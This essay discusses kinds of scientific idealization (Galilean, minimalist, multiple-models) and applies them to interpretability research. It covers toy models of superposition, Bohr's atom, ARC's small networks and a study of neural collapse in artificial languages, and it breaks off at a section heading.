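# Galilean De-idealization and Multiple-Models Idealization in Interpretability Research

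## Kinds of idealization and how to tell them apart

Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. The networks that matter most, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of adjustable numbers or more. Researchers often start with a network that has only a few dozen such numbers and is trained on artificial data, because they can inspect all of it. They hope to learn about the large network from the small one. The small network could be a first draft, which researchers will correct and enlarge until it describes the large one, or a permanent tool, worth keeping however good the alternatives become. Philosophers of science have long asked which of these roles models play in physics, chemistry and ecology.

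### The networks

A neural network computes in steps called *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a new list. The numbers in these lists are called *activations*, and they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Most networks also apply a simple nonlinear function between the additions, because without one a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. A common choice in small research networks is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

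Today's large language models are mostly *transformers*. A transformer processes text as a sequence of word fragments, and its layers both move information between positions and compute on each position separately. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, which means that many activations carry it together rather than any single one. To find these directions, they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, on the activations of the first. The autoencoder rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, and researchers hope people can understand the features in that list.

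### Distorting, omitting, correcting

A model's *target* is the real system the modeller wants to learn about, which in interpretability is usually a trained language model. An *idealization* deliberately distorts the target by assuming something the modeller knows is false, while an *abstraction* only leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives an example of each. A physicist who treats the ice on a rink as frictionless is idealizing, because real ice has a little friction. An astronomer who considers only the planets' positions and ignores their other properties is abstracting. The two often occur together, as when the same astronomer also treats the planets as perfect spheres, which is an idealization.

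The difference matters for judging small networks. If a researcher builds one without the parts that move information between positions in a text, nobody can learn about those parts from it. If the researcher trains it on data in which every property occurs independently of the others, the model rests on a false assumption about language, where properties occur in clusters. This can mislead people as well as limit what they learn.

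*De-idealization* means removing or correcting an idealization, or checking a simplified model against a more realistic description. Adding friction back into the ice rink model is an obvious example. Luo and Chua (2026) emphasize checking in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. They argue that scientists mainly need a justification for trusting inferences from the idealized model, which they can have without removing every distortion. How far idealizations can be removed is disputed, and the answer affects whether to treat an idealized model as a first draft or a permanent tool.

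### Three reasons to distort

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg found that accounts of idealization differed widely and showed little sign of converging. He proposed sorting idealizations by why scientists make them.

In *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, Rohwer and Rice (2013) quote Weisberg's definition of *Galilean idealization* as "the practice of introducing distortions into theories with the goal of simplifying theories", so that people can compute with them. The name goes back to Galileo, who wanted to know how bodies fall in a vacuum. He had no vacuum, so he studied the least resisting medium he could get and assumed that bodies would fall in roughly the same way in a vacuum.

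Weisberg's modern example is quantum chemistry. A molecule's wavefunction is the mathematical object that determines its energy and shape. Chemists can write down the equation for it, but because every electron repels every other, they cannot solve it exactly except in the very simplest cases. They use approximations instead. One standard scheme, the Hartree-Fock method, treats each electron as moving in the average field of the rest, although chemists know that electrons avoid one another individually. As computers improved, chemists added this behavior back, using methods that need steeply more computation as molecules get larger (for one widely used method, doubling the molecule multiplies the work by roughly 128). The justification for the cruder approximation was practical, so, as Rohwer and Rice observe, it disappears once science overcomes the practical obstacle, and the distortion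 should then be removed.

A *minimalist idealization* is meant to stay in the model. The modeller wants to explain a phenomenon using a model that contains "only the core causal factors which gave rise to the phenomenon". For example, one explanation of Boyle's law, by which halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, assumes that gas molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but in a gas at low pressure the collisions make no difference to the prediction. On the account of the philosopher Michael Strevens, which Weisberg cites as an instance of this kind, the false assumption is useful because it marks collisions as irrelevant. Another standard case is the Ising model of a magnet, which consists of points that can each be in one of two states and that influence only their neighbours. Physicists use it to study how magnetism sets in abruptly as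 a material cools, and a faster computer gives them no reason to add the atomic detail of iron. In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) attribute the whole difference between the Galilean and minimalist kinds to the role of correction: the defence of a Galilean idealization depends on the prospect of correcting it, while correcting a minimalist one would add nothing to what it explains.

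*Multiple-models idealization* is "the practice of building multiple related but incompatible models" of one phenomenon, without expecting a single best model to emerge. Weisberg's example is the US National Weather Service, which used three models of global atmospheric circulation. The models made different false assumptions about the physics of weather, so they were incompatible and none was right. The forecasters kept all three because using them together gave better forecasts than relying on any one. *Model Pluralism* (Veit 2019) explains that a forecaster who consults only the model with the best record still throws information away. Another argument for keeping several models comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who held that generality, realism and precision trade off against each other, so no single model can maximize all three.

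Weisberg's list has critics. *Spacetime Models for Cosmology* (2025) also distinguishes three types of idealization, but only the Galilean type appears on both lists. Rohwer and Rice accept Weisberg's three kinds and argue for a fourth, based on the Hawk-Dove game from evolutionary biology. Animals of one species often hold back when they fight over a resource. This is puzzling if selection acts on individuals, since fiercer fighters should win more and leave more offspring. In the game, Hawks fight until one of them is injured, and Doves display but retreat if attacked. If the resource is worth V and an injury costs C, with C larger than V, neither strategy can take over, and the share of Hawks settles at V/C. The model assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction and random pairing. Biologists don't intend to remove these assumptions as computers improve, so the idealization is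 not Galilean. It is not minimalist either, because the model doesn't isolate the real causes of restraint in any actual species. Biologists use the model to find out whether individual selection *could* produce restraint.

A researcher may train a small network only to show that something can happen in a network. Showing that it is possible doesn't imply that it happens in any particular language model. The small network can serve this purpose without being de-idealized or supplemented with other models.

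### What a modeller is aiming at

Each kind of idealization has what Weisberg calls a *representational ideal*, a goal that guides what the modeller includes and how accurate the model should be. The most demanding is COMPLETENESS, which requires a model to include every property of the target and every outside cause that acts on it, all as precisely as possible. Nobody achieves this, but modellers can still use the ideal to rank models, preferring those with more true detail, and to direct their research. COMPLETENESS is the ideal behind Galilean idealization. For example, a chemist who uses a crude wavefunction knows it falls short of the ideal and intends to bring it closer over time.

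Another ideal, 1-CAUSAL, requires a model to include only the primary causal factors. It is the natural ideal for minimalist idealization, and it differs from a weaker version of COMPLETENESS because adding something true can make a model worse by its standard. Under MAXOUT, the goal is the most accurate and precise output, by whatever means. An opaque formula that forecasts rain well satisfies it, even if nothing inside the formula corresponds to anything in the atmosphere. P-GENERAL requires a model to apply to as many possible systems as it can, including ones that don't exist. The rationale is that a framework covering many possibilities explains the actual cases more deeply.

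Multiple-models idealization has no ideal of its own in this sense. The weather forecasters pursued a single ideal, MAXOUT, and found that a set of models served it best. An ecologist may pursue several ideals at once, and these conflict because the model that covers the most possible species will usually be too imprecise to predict the size of one population next spring. A sensible response is to build one model for generality and another for prediction, and to judge each by its own standard. The justification has the same structure in all such cases: a given model need not do everything, because other models make up for what it lacks.

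In a later chapter Weisberg, in *Validating Idealized Models*, made the link between purpose and standard more exact. He lists the features of the model and of the target, counting both how they behave and the mechanisms that make them behave so, gives more weight to the features that matter for the purpose, and scores the match. In simplified form:

similarity = shared / (shared + only in the model + only in the target)

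A score of 1 means that the model and its target match in every listed respect, and a score of 0 means that they share nothing. Which terms count depends on the model's purpose. If the modeller wants the model to be as accurate as possible, all of them count. For a minimal model, the term "only in the target" is left out, because the target may have any number of features that the model lacks. If the modeller wants only to show how a phenomenon could arise, the mechanisms are also left out, and the model only has to behave as the target does.

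Weisberg uses two models of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe, which were a patchwork of gaps and stands of different ages. The simpler one, by the ecologist Christian Wissel, is a flat grid. Each cell cycles from open ground through birch and mixed woodland to mature beech, then back to open ground. When an old beech falls, its neighbour to the north is exposed to the sun and becomes more likely to die. Patches form when the grid starts in a random state. A later model named BEFORE adds four height layers, tree crowns that block light, and storms. Patches form in this model too, and the effects of an extreme storm take about a century to disappear. Wissel's model could not have predicted this because it has no storms.

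Weisberg agrees that ecologists judged BEFORE to be better than Wissel's model, but he resists describing BEFORE as the more accurate model and Wissel's as a draft. Wissel's model omits the height of the trees rather than misrepresenting it. This omission is a considerable shortcoming by the standard of full accuracy, but not by the minimal standard, provided the fall of a neighbouring tree really is a leading cause of the patches. We therefore need to know what a model was for before we can tell how far it falls short.

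### One model, two kinds

This has an awkward consequence, which Weisberg brings out with the simplest model of a chemical bond. Chemists often treat two bonded atoms as two balls on a spring. If x is the distance by which the bond departs from its resting length and k is the stiffness of the spring, the stored energy is

V(x) = ½kx²

and the pair vibrates at a frequency that depends only on the stiffness and the masses:

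ν = (1/2π)√(k/μ)

where μ, the reduced mass, combines the masses of the two atoms. The model is false in a familiar way. Pull a real bond far enough and it breaks, while the ideal spring pulls back harder for ever. The error is measurable, too. In quantum mechanics the spring has evenly spaced energy levels, and those of a real bond crowd together as the energy rises. Hydrogen chloride needs about 2,886 units (inverse centimetres, the spectroscopist's measure) to reach its first excited level of vibration. The spring model therefore puts the second at 5,772, and the measured value is about 5,668.

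Suppose that two chemists use this model. One wants a full account of how molecules vibrate and uses the spring because a realistic energy curve for a molecule of many atoms, with all its vibrations affecting each other, is too hard to compute. This chemist treats the missing hundred units as an error to correct later, so the idealization is Galilean. The other wants to know why bonds have characteristic frequencies at all, and holds that stiffness and mass make the difference. Replacing the hydrogen with its heavier isotope deuterium lowers the frequency by a factor of about 1.4, as the formula predicts. The second chemist already knows that real bonds break and has no plan to add this to the model, so for this chemist the same spring is a minimalist idealization.

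Two scientists can use the same equations to model the same molecule and still be making different kinds of idealization, because the kind depends on how each would justify the model. Even a complete description of the model and its target would not settle which kind is present. Likewise, a small neural network's architecture does not show which kind of idealization it involves. The person who built a network with a handful of weights may treat it as a first step toward a more realistic model, while a colleague treats it as a finished explanation. The kind can also change over time, if hope of a realistic successor fades and people keep using the network for other reasons.

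### A test by lifespan

Scientists' intentions are hard to observe and seldom stated in philosophical terms. It is easier to check what scientists do when computing power and mathematics improve enough to remove the obstacle that made a simplification attractive, and the three justifications lead us to expect different behavior. If the idealization was Galilean, its users should remove it, or at least replace it with a smaller distortion, and adopt the better model. If it was minimalist, they should keep it even when the detailed version is no harder to use. They may run the detailed version once to confirm that the extra factors make no difference, then return to the simple one to explain. If it belonged to a set of multiple models, individual models may improve, but the set should not shrink towards one, and people should use some of the new computing power and mathematics to build more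 models.

While the obstacle to removing a simplification remains, its persistence is not evidence against the Galilean reading, since chemists with slow computers also kept their crude wavefunctions. The informative cases are those in which researchers gained the means to remove the simplification, because we can then see whether they removed it.

A field can use several models without practising multiple-models idealization. Veit cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that a field may sensibly divide its labour among rival theories to find the right one, which is compatible with a Galilean programme. Veit also endorses the philosopher Angela Potochnik's complaint that multiple-models idealization is so broad as to be a "dustbin category". Nearly every science uses more than one model, so if that were enough, the label would apply to nearly everything. To qualify, models must describe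 the same target in ways that cannot all be true, and their users must have a reason to keep them separate that would still hold with better technology.

The test also depends on how researchers justify a simplification, not on whether they succeed in replacing it. Researchers can sincerely intend to replace a simplification and never manage it, so a statement of intent and a record of what happened are separate pieces of evidence. In that case the idealization is still Galilean in intent, even though it turns out to be permanent. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) would recognise this possibility, since they ask in *Idealization* how far idealization is a permanent feature of science.

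In quantum chemistry the obstacle is calculation, because nobody can compute the exact wavefunction of a large molecule. A language model's developer, by contrast, has every weight and can run the network on any text, so in one sense a complete and perfectly accurate representation of the target already exists, but a person can't understand it. Interpretability research is therefore limited only partly by computing power, and also by a shortage of methods that turn billions of weights into something a person can follow. If researchers treat a small network as a Galilean idealization, we can expect them to go back and replace its false assumptions one by one as such methods reach larger networks.

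## What the toy model of superposition assumes

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks with as few as two weights to explain why some neurons in very large networks respond to one recognizable thing while others respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Researchers call each number in a layer a *neuron* when the layer applies its nonlinear function to each number separately. In image-recognition networks, some neurons respond to a single thing, such as a curve or a dog's floppy ear. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

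*Superposition* would explain the jumble. A layer with m neurons has m dimensions, so at most m directions can be at right angles to one another. If the angles may differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. A network could then represent many more features than it has dimensions, but an active feature would make the features that overlap with it look slightly active too, which is called *interference*. Interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

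Researchers had proposed superposition before, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration. Demonstrating it in a language model is hard because nobody has a list of the model's features to check against, so they made up the features themselves.

### Compress and recover

The network receives a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. It squeezes them into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to get x back:

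h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns, and its i-th column, Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped. The *biases* in b are constants that training adjusts along with the weights. Training tries to lower a score, the *loss*:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In words: square the error on each feature, multiply it by that feature's importance Iᵢ, and add up over all features and inputs.

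The inputs are artificial. Each feature is zero with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues wanted the data to share three properties with the real world: most features are rare (few words refer to Martin Luther King), features outnumber a network's neurons, and some features are more useful than others.

The blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why the same weights can both store and recover features. If the columns of W were all of length 1 and at right angles, Wᵀ would undo W exactly. That is impossible when n is larger than m, but the columns can come close. Using one grid also makes the network easy to read, because the diagonal of the n-by-n grid WᵀW shows how strongly the network stores each feature and the other entries show which features interfere. The bias can supply the average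 value of a feature the network doesn't store as a guess. For stored features, a negative bias can push small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, and we can work it out by hand. Both features have importance 1, and each is active independently with probability p = 1 − S.

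One option is to store them in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with zero biases. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, the first output is exactly right and the ReLU turns the second into zero, which is right as well. Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². Suppose x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2. The outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are off by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The total squared error is always twice the square of the smaller value, and that square averages 1/6 for two random numbers between 0 and 1. The expected cost is

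p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

The other option is to give the whole dimension to the first feature, W = [1, 0], and let the bias guess the mean of the second, p/2. The first feature then costs nothing, and the second costs its variance, which is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

p/3 − p²/4

Superposition has the lower loss when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1 its loss is 0.0033, compared with 0.0308 for the alternative, a factor of about nine. The factor grows as the features get rarer, because the loss from superposition shrinks with p² and the other only with p. The ReLU is essential here because without it, an active first feature would make the second output −x₁ instead of leaving it at zero.

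At p = 4/7, the weights jump from [1, −1] to [1, 0], and the slope of the lowest achievable loss drops from 8/21 to 1/21. The threshold depends on the features' relative importance, and falls to p = 0.16 if the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a range of sparsities and relative importances, and found sharp changes in both the trained and the calculated weights. They describe these as phase changes, by analogy with water freezing.

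In a comment that accompanies the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found a third solution, which had surprised even the model's designers. Both weights are close to 1/√2 and have the same sign, so the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them and cannot tell them apart. In our example the loss is again p/3 − p²/4, the same as for keeping one feature and guessing the other. McGrath also found that the best weights can differ from the round numbers above and that some of the transitions are smooth. At p = 4/7, for instance, increasing the size of the opposite weights from 1 to about 1.06 reduces their loss from 0.109 to 0.105, so superposition is still the better option for p slightly above 4/7.

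### Larger versions

Elhage and colleagues gave the toy model 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions. A version without the ReLU stored the 5 most important features and dropped the other 15, however sparse the data. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the ReLU version began to store additional features in opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones, and eventually stored all of them in superposition.

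The arrangements were surprisingly regular. Five features in two dimensions formed a pentagon when each was absent 90% of the time. To study larger cases, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the team defined the share of a dimension that a feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction vector, and Ŵᵢ is that vector rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including this one, overlap with its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. Elhage and colleagues report that the trained networks' scores, rather than spreading smoothly, clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms). A square antiprism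 is roughly a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Several of these shapes also solve the old physics problem of how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere.

Real networks compute with features as well as storing them, so *Toy Models of Superposition* also describes a version trained to compute the absolute value of each input. This version adds a ReLU on the hidden layer and uses separate weights into and out of that layer. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so the network's 40 neurons could handle 20 features without superposition, but it was given 100 features. Each neuron handled a single feature when features were common, but when they were very rare, every neuron handled many and the network still computed useful approximations.

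Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the basic results before publication, so there is little reason to doubt how the toy model behaves. Redwood's researchers added that the phase boundaries look quite different with other nonlinear functions, which is a reason not to apply a threshold such as 4/7 to anything else.

### The imagined larger network

The list x represents the activations of an imagined network so large that every feature has its own neuron, rather than text or any other input to a language model. h represents the smaller network that we can observe. Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If they are right, interpretability researchers have a definite object to look for, the larger network, and this hope helped inspire sparse autoencoders.

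The experiments only partly support the hypothesis. The basic model shows that a network can store features in superposition, and the absolute-value version shows that it can perform one simple computation on them. A language model may well represent more features than it has neurons, but that alone wouldn't show that it simulates a larger network. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a mathematical study of computation in superposition, points out that several mechanisms are consistent with a layer that has far fewer neurons than features.

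Elhage and colleagues described their main contribution as a direct demonstration that superposition occurs in artificial networks, which suggested that it might also occur in practice. They said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Biologists use the Hawk-Dove game in a similar way, to show that something can happen. But Elhage and colleagues also called the toy models "useful proxies" for the superposition they suspected in real networks, which is a stronger claim because a proxy has to resemble its target. Their evidence was that the model's predictions fitted what researchers already knew about neurons. For example, later layers of the image network InceptionV1 contain more neurons that respond to unrelated things, as one would expect if later layers represent more specialized and therefore rarer features. The fit is encouraging, though the team knew these facts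 when it designed the model. They expected superposition to generalize but were much less certain about the geometry, which they thought was probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

### An inventory

In the follow-up paper *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) identified a further assumption, that the earlier networks always had fresh training data and so had no opportunity to memorize examples. The table lists this with the model's other main simplifications. A simplification has a dial if researchers can change it gradually from its value in the toy model towards a realistic one and see where the results change.

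| Simplification | Distortion or omission | Is there a dial? | Did the authors flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features occur independently | Distortion | Yes, the strength of the correlations | Yes, and they tried some exceptions |
| The list of features is known and fixed | Distortion | Only for the length of the list | Yes |
| Each feature has one direction | Distortion for any feature that needs more | In whole steps (two dimensions, three) | Yes, as a hypothesis |
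| Training data are unlimited | Distortion | Yes, the number of examples | Henighan and colleagues did in 2023 |
| The task is to reconstruct the input | Distortion | Partly, by mixing in another task | Yes, and they tried absolute values |
| The same weights store and recover | Distortion | Yes, a penalty on differences between two sets of weights | They defended it in 2022; Henighan and colleagues called separate weights more faithful |
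| No attention (the parts that move information between positions in a text) | Omission | No | Only in general caveats |
| No depth | Omission | In whole steps (one more layer) | Only in general caveats |
| No next-token objective (predicting the next word fragment) | Omission | Not until the network handles text | Only in general caveats |

The assumptions that can be relaxed gradually all concern the data or how the weights are trained. A researcher can add correlations, limit the data and separate the two sets of weights while keeping recognizably the same network, and can therefore tell which change made a result disappear. Attention and text require a different network, which changes several things at once, so any of them could explain why a result fails there.

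Some of the entries are debatable. "Known and fixed" combines two assumptions. The first, that researchers know the features, is about the researchers, and it makes the toy model useful. The second, that a definite list of features exists, is about the network being modeled, and Elhage and colleagues were not committed to it. They often imagined an infinite number of features of ever smaller importance. They also considered three definitions of a feature and tentatively chose a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. By that definition, the list for today's language models depends on networks that nobody has built.

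The assumption of one direction per feature is a distortion only where it is false, and how often that happens is an open question. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that the toy model depends on this assumption, since it effectively defines a feature as a direction. Elhage and colleagues argued for the assumption because most of a network's computation is multiplying and adding, which can read a direction in a single step. They also gave an example of a nonlinear code that packs two numbers into one more accurately than a direction can, but suspected that such codes would be hard for networks to learn. A 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, observes that curved or dense structure in real networks limits where the theory's assumptions hold but does not contradict anything proved from them. Likewise, the 4/7 in our example is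 correct for independent features whether or not any language model has them.

The last row is also hard to classify as purely omission or distortion. Leaving out next-word prediction does not in itself misdescribe language models, but a network needs some training objective, and the toy model is trained to reconstruct its input instead. Training a language model does not reward it for preserving a feature that never helps predict text. In the toy model, the importance weights Iᵢ, chosen by hand, stand in for a feature's usefulness in prediction.

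The table could also include two smaller distortions, both easy to vary. All features usually have the same sparsity, and the values of active features are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues called the uniform distribution arbitrary and thought other distributions just as natural.

Researchers were still using the model in 2026, but only some of their changes make it more realistic. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies superposition under realistic data, where features are correlated, which makes the model less idealized. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) varies weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights, to control how much superposition forms. This corrects none of the false assumptions in the table. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) keeps the 2022 equations and gives every feature the same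 importance, although unequal importance was one of the three realistic properties that the original data were meant to have. This change makes it easier to distinguish networks that store only some of their features in superposition from those that store all of them. It also makes the model less like a language model, which suggests that greater realism was not the only aim.

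## The Galilean view: toy models as first steps toward realistic networks

On the Galilean view, the table of simplifications above is a list of work to do. Elhage and colleagues made features independent as a starting point. Later researchers will let features depend on one another, add attention and text, and eventually arrive at an account of a real language model. The best defence of this approach comes from the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who was answering Nancy Cartwright's claim that explanation in physics has little to do with truth. In *Galilean Idealization* (1985), McMullin used his favourite example, the atom, to argue that we can still learn what the world is like from a false model, provided scientists can correct it in the right way.

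### Bohr's atom

In 1913 Niels Bohr described hydrogen as one electron circling a nucleus on one of a fixed set of orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3, .... On orbit n the electron has an energy of −13.6/n² electronvolts, and the atom gives off light when the electron drops to a lower orbit. The model predicted the main colours of hydrogen's light well, although Bohr knew that some of its assumptions were false. It treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy, so that it stayed still, and it applied Newton's mechanics to the electron, which moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light on the lowest orbit.

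Physicists corrected both. Bohr's figures for ionized helium differed slightly from laboratory measurements. With a nucleus that cannot move, ionized helium's energies are exactly four times hydrogen's. Giving each nucleus its real mass, so that it moves slightly, changes the ratio to 4.0016, which removed most of the discrepancy.

The electron's speed took longer. Spectroscopists had known since 1887 that one of hydrogen's lines is really a close pair. Bohr tried adding relativity to circular orbits and could account for only about a third of the deviation. Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativity and elliptical orbits together. A second whole number, k, gives the shape of the orbit, from k = n for a circle down to k = 1 for the longest ellipse. In Newton's mechanics the shape makes no difference to the energy. With relativity it does, because an electron on a long ellipse moves very fast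 when it is close to the nucleus:

E(n, k) ≈ −(13.6/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)]

Here α is the 1/137 from above. For n = 2, the energies of the circle and the ellipse differ by 0.000045 electronvolts, about one part in 75,000. This splitting, called the *fine structure*, accounts for the pair of lines. Setting α to zero recovers Bohr's formula. Luo and Chua treat this as part of the justification for having used Bohr's model, because it shows that the model's successes did not depend on ignoring relativity.

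McMullin wrote that in a good model, corrections like these "are suggested by the model itself". Anyone who pictures the atom as a small solar system already has reason to think that the nucleus moves and that orbits can be elliptical, so when a prediction failed, physicists knew where to look. McMullin inferred that the original model must have matched the atom's real structure at least roughly, or the corrections would not have worked.

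Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, calls this inference "a cheap way out", and the later history gives some grounds for suspicion. Sommerfeld's formula gives the right numbers, and physicists still use it, but he derived it from a badly wrong picture in which electrons follow definite orbits. Physicists have since abandoned such orbits and now derive the formula from quantum mechanics and electron spin.

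### Three conditions

McMullin's account implies three conditions for a research programme to count as Galilean. The first is that its members know what they distorted, since an unnoticed false assumption is simply a mistake. McMullin did allow for some ignorance. Some idealizations omit things that scientists know to matter, such as the motion of the nucleus, while others leave open what nobody has yet thought of. Electron spin, which physicists introduced in 1925, was an example of the second kind, and McMullin conceded that Bohr's model had given no reason to expect it. Language models presumably also have important properties that nobody has yet thought of.

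Corrections must also follow from the model, rather than being chosen only to fit the data. Schindler (2017), in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, describes a change that physicists found objectionable. In the nineteenth-century theory of gases, the ratio of two heat capacities is (f + 2)/f, where f is the number of independent ways a molecule can store energy. The measured ratio for oxygen and nitrogen was about 1.4. A pair of atoms that moves, rotates and vibrates has f = 6, which gives 1.33. Ludwig Boltzmann left out the vibration, so that f = 5, and got exactly 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell objected that the light from gases showed that their molecules vibrate, and nothing in the theory explained why the vibration shouldn't count. Quantum mechanics later justified Boltzmann's change. An ad hoc change can therefore be correct, but it is not evidence that the model guides its own correction.

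Finally, each correction has to improve the fit to the target. Adding complexity doesn't bring a toy model closer to language models unless the model then predicts more about them. But the improvement can be small. Luo and Chua point out that McMullin asked scientists only to add complexities back "gradually", and the proton in Sommerfeld's model still had no internal parts. By this standard, researchers don't have to get from a toy model with two features to a production model in one step.

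### What researchers have written

Interpretability researchers rarely discuss idealization under that name, but some have said explicitly that they want to work in steps. "Toy Models of Superposition" ends with a list of open questions that includes "How realistic are these toy models?" Other questions on the list are how superposition changes when features are not independent, and whether anyone could estimate how important and how sparse the features of real networks are, perhaps by training networks of several sizes and working backwards from their losses. Such an estimate would replace a convenient value with a measured one, much like the correction for the nucleus.

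Elhage and colleagues had already made one correction of their own. Before the network that computes absolute values, they tried one with a ReLU on its hidden layer that only had to reproduce its input. They added the ReLU to make the hidden layer resemble a layer of real neurons, but it only hindered this task, and the network learned to get around it. When given biases, for example, the network made them all positive, which kept its neurons in the range where a ReLU does nothing. Elhage and colleagues called this "a significant weakness". They could see from the failure that the choice of task was the assumption to replace, so they switched to a task that requires the ReLU.

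Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote "We'd like a more realistic toy model" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a later note from Anthropic, after noticing that real and spurious connections between features, which were easy to tell apart in the original toy model, overlapped in a small transformer. Here an observation of a network closer to the target prompted the change, as the helium measurements had for Bohr. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* drops the independence assumption. Its inputs record which common words occur in each of about 1.6 million passages of text, so the correlations come from real language, and the researchers still know every feature.

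The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, makes a related argument about size. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC argues that people probably have to find networks with a few hundred parameters "pretty easy" to understand before they can fully understand networks with billions. So far, ARC more or less fully understands one with 32. It thinks researchers who want full understanding have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous networks rather than fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

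ARC's steps, however, increase in difficulty rather than realism. Understanding a network that finds the second-largest number is an easier problem of the same general type as understanding a language model, and researchers would carry their method over to the next network. The small network is not a false description of a language model, so although ARC shares the Galilean hope of working up from small to large, it has no list of false assumptions about language models to correct.

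### Three toy languages

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) took the most deliberate steps toward realism in *Structure Before Collapse*. They built three artificial languages, each more like real language than the last, to try to resolve a conflict between a theory and an obvious fact about language models.

The theory concerns *neural collapse*. Suppose a network is trained to sort inputs into equally common classes, with exactly one right answer for each input, until almost no error is left. All inputs of one class then end up with the same last-layer activations, and all classes end up equally far apart, so pictures of cars are as far from pictures of trucks as from pictures of dogs. Theorists usually derive this from a model in which training can set the activations to any values, regardless of the input. Long passages of text almost never recur, so each one effectively has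 a single right next word in training. The theory therefore predicts that language models won't represent which passages are similar, but they clearly do represent that "Mary broke the" should be followed by something rigid and inanimate.

In the first language, an input consists of a unique number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape. The right answer to "768, dark red, small circle" is "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight possible answers, and the general category "red" never appears in the input. The second language has sentences with determiners, adjectives, subjects, verbs and objects. The network has to predict the object, whose category depends on the categories of the subject and verb together, much as "the cat devoured the" makes "tuna" more likely than "cookie". Some categories are far more common than others, as in real languages. In the third language, brackets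 mark a tree structure, and the category of the last word depends on a word whose place in the sentence varies with the shape of the tree. Linguists use the relation between these two positions in the tree to describe which noun a pronoun can refer to.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on each language and repeatedly measured how similar the last-layer activations were for every pair of inputs. They compared the results with two predictions. One is that similarity depends on how many categories two inputs share. The other, which corresponds to neural collapse, is that similarity depends only on whether the inputs have the same answer.

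In all three languages, the activations first became grouped by shared categories, although training did not directly reward this, and later moved away from this grouping. For some networks trained on colours and shapes, the early correlation with the category prediction was close to 1. The rise and decline were generally stronger in larger networks, so the early structure was not a side effect of limited capacity.

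The early structure appeared again after each change of language, but the collapse became less clean. In the second language, irregularities remained at the end of training, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to the unequal frequencies. In the third, the category structure peaked later and never fully disappeared, especially in narrow networks. Someone who had studied only colours and shapes would have expected a more complete collapse than the other languages produced, and a series of increasingly realistic models ought to reveal this kind of difference.

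The study does well on McMullin's first two requirements. Zhao and colleagues state which unrealistic assumptions remain. Their networks predict one word per example instead of every word, and see the same examples thousands of times, whereas language models see mostly fresh text. The main correction also follows from the theory, because the experiments restore the inputs that the theory left out "by design." But the experiments do not test whether the target, a language model trained on ordinary text, goes through the same phases. The languages are also not cumulative, since the third drops the parts of speech that the second introduced.

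Zhao and colleagues also used minimalist reasoning, the opposite approach to the staircase in the same paper. They built a network that has no attention or depth and ignores the order of its inputs, and found the same rise and decline in the colour and shape language. They concluded that attention and depth don't seem to be necessary for the effect.

### Ruling things out

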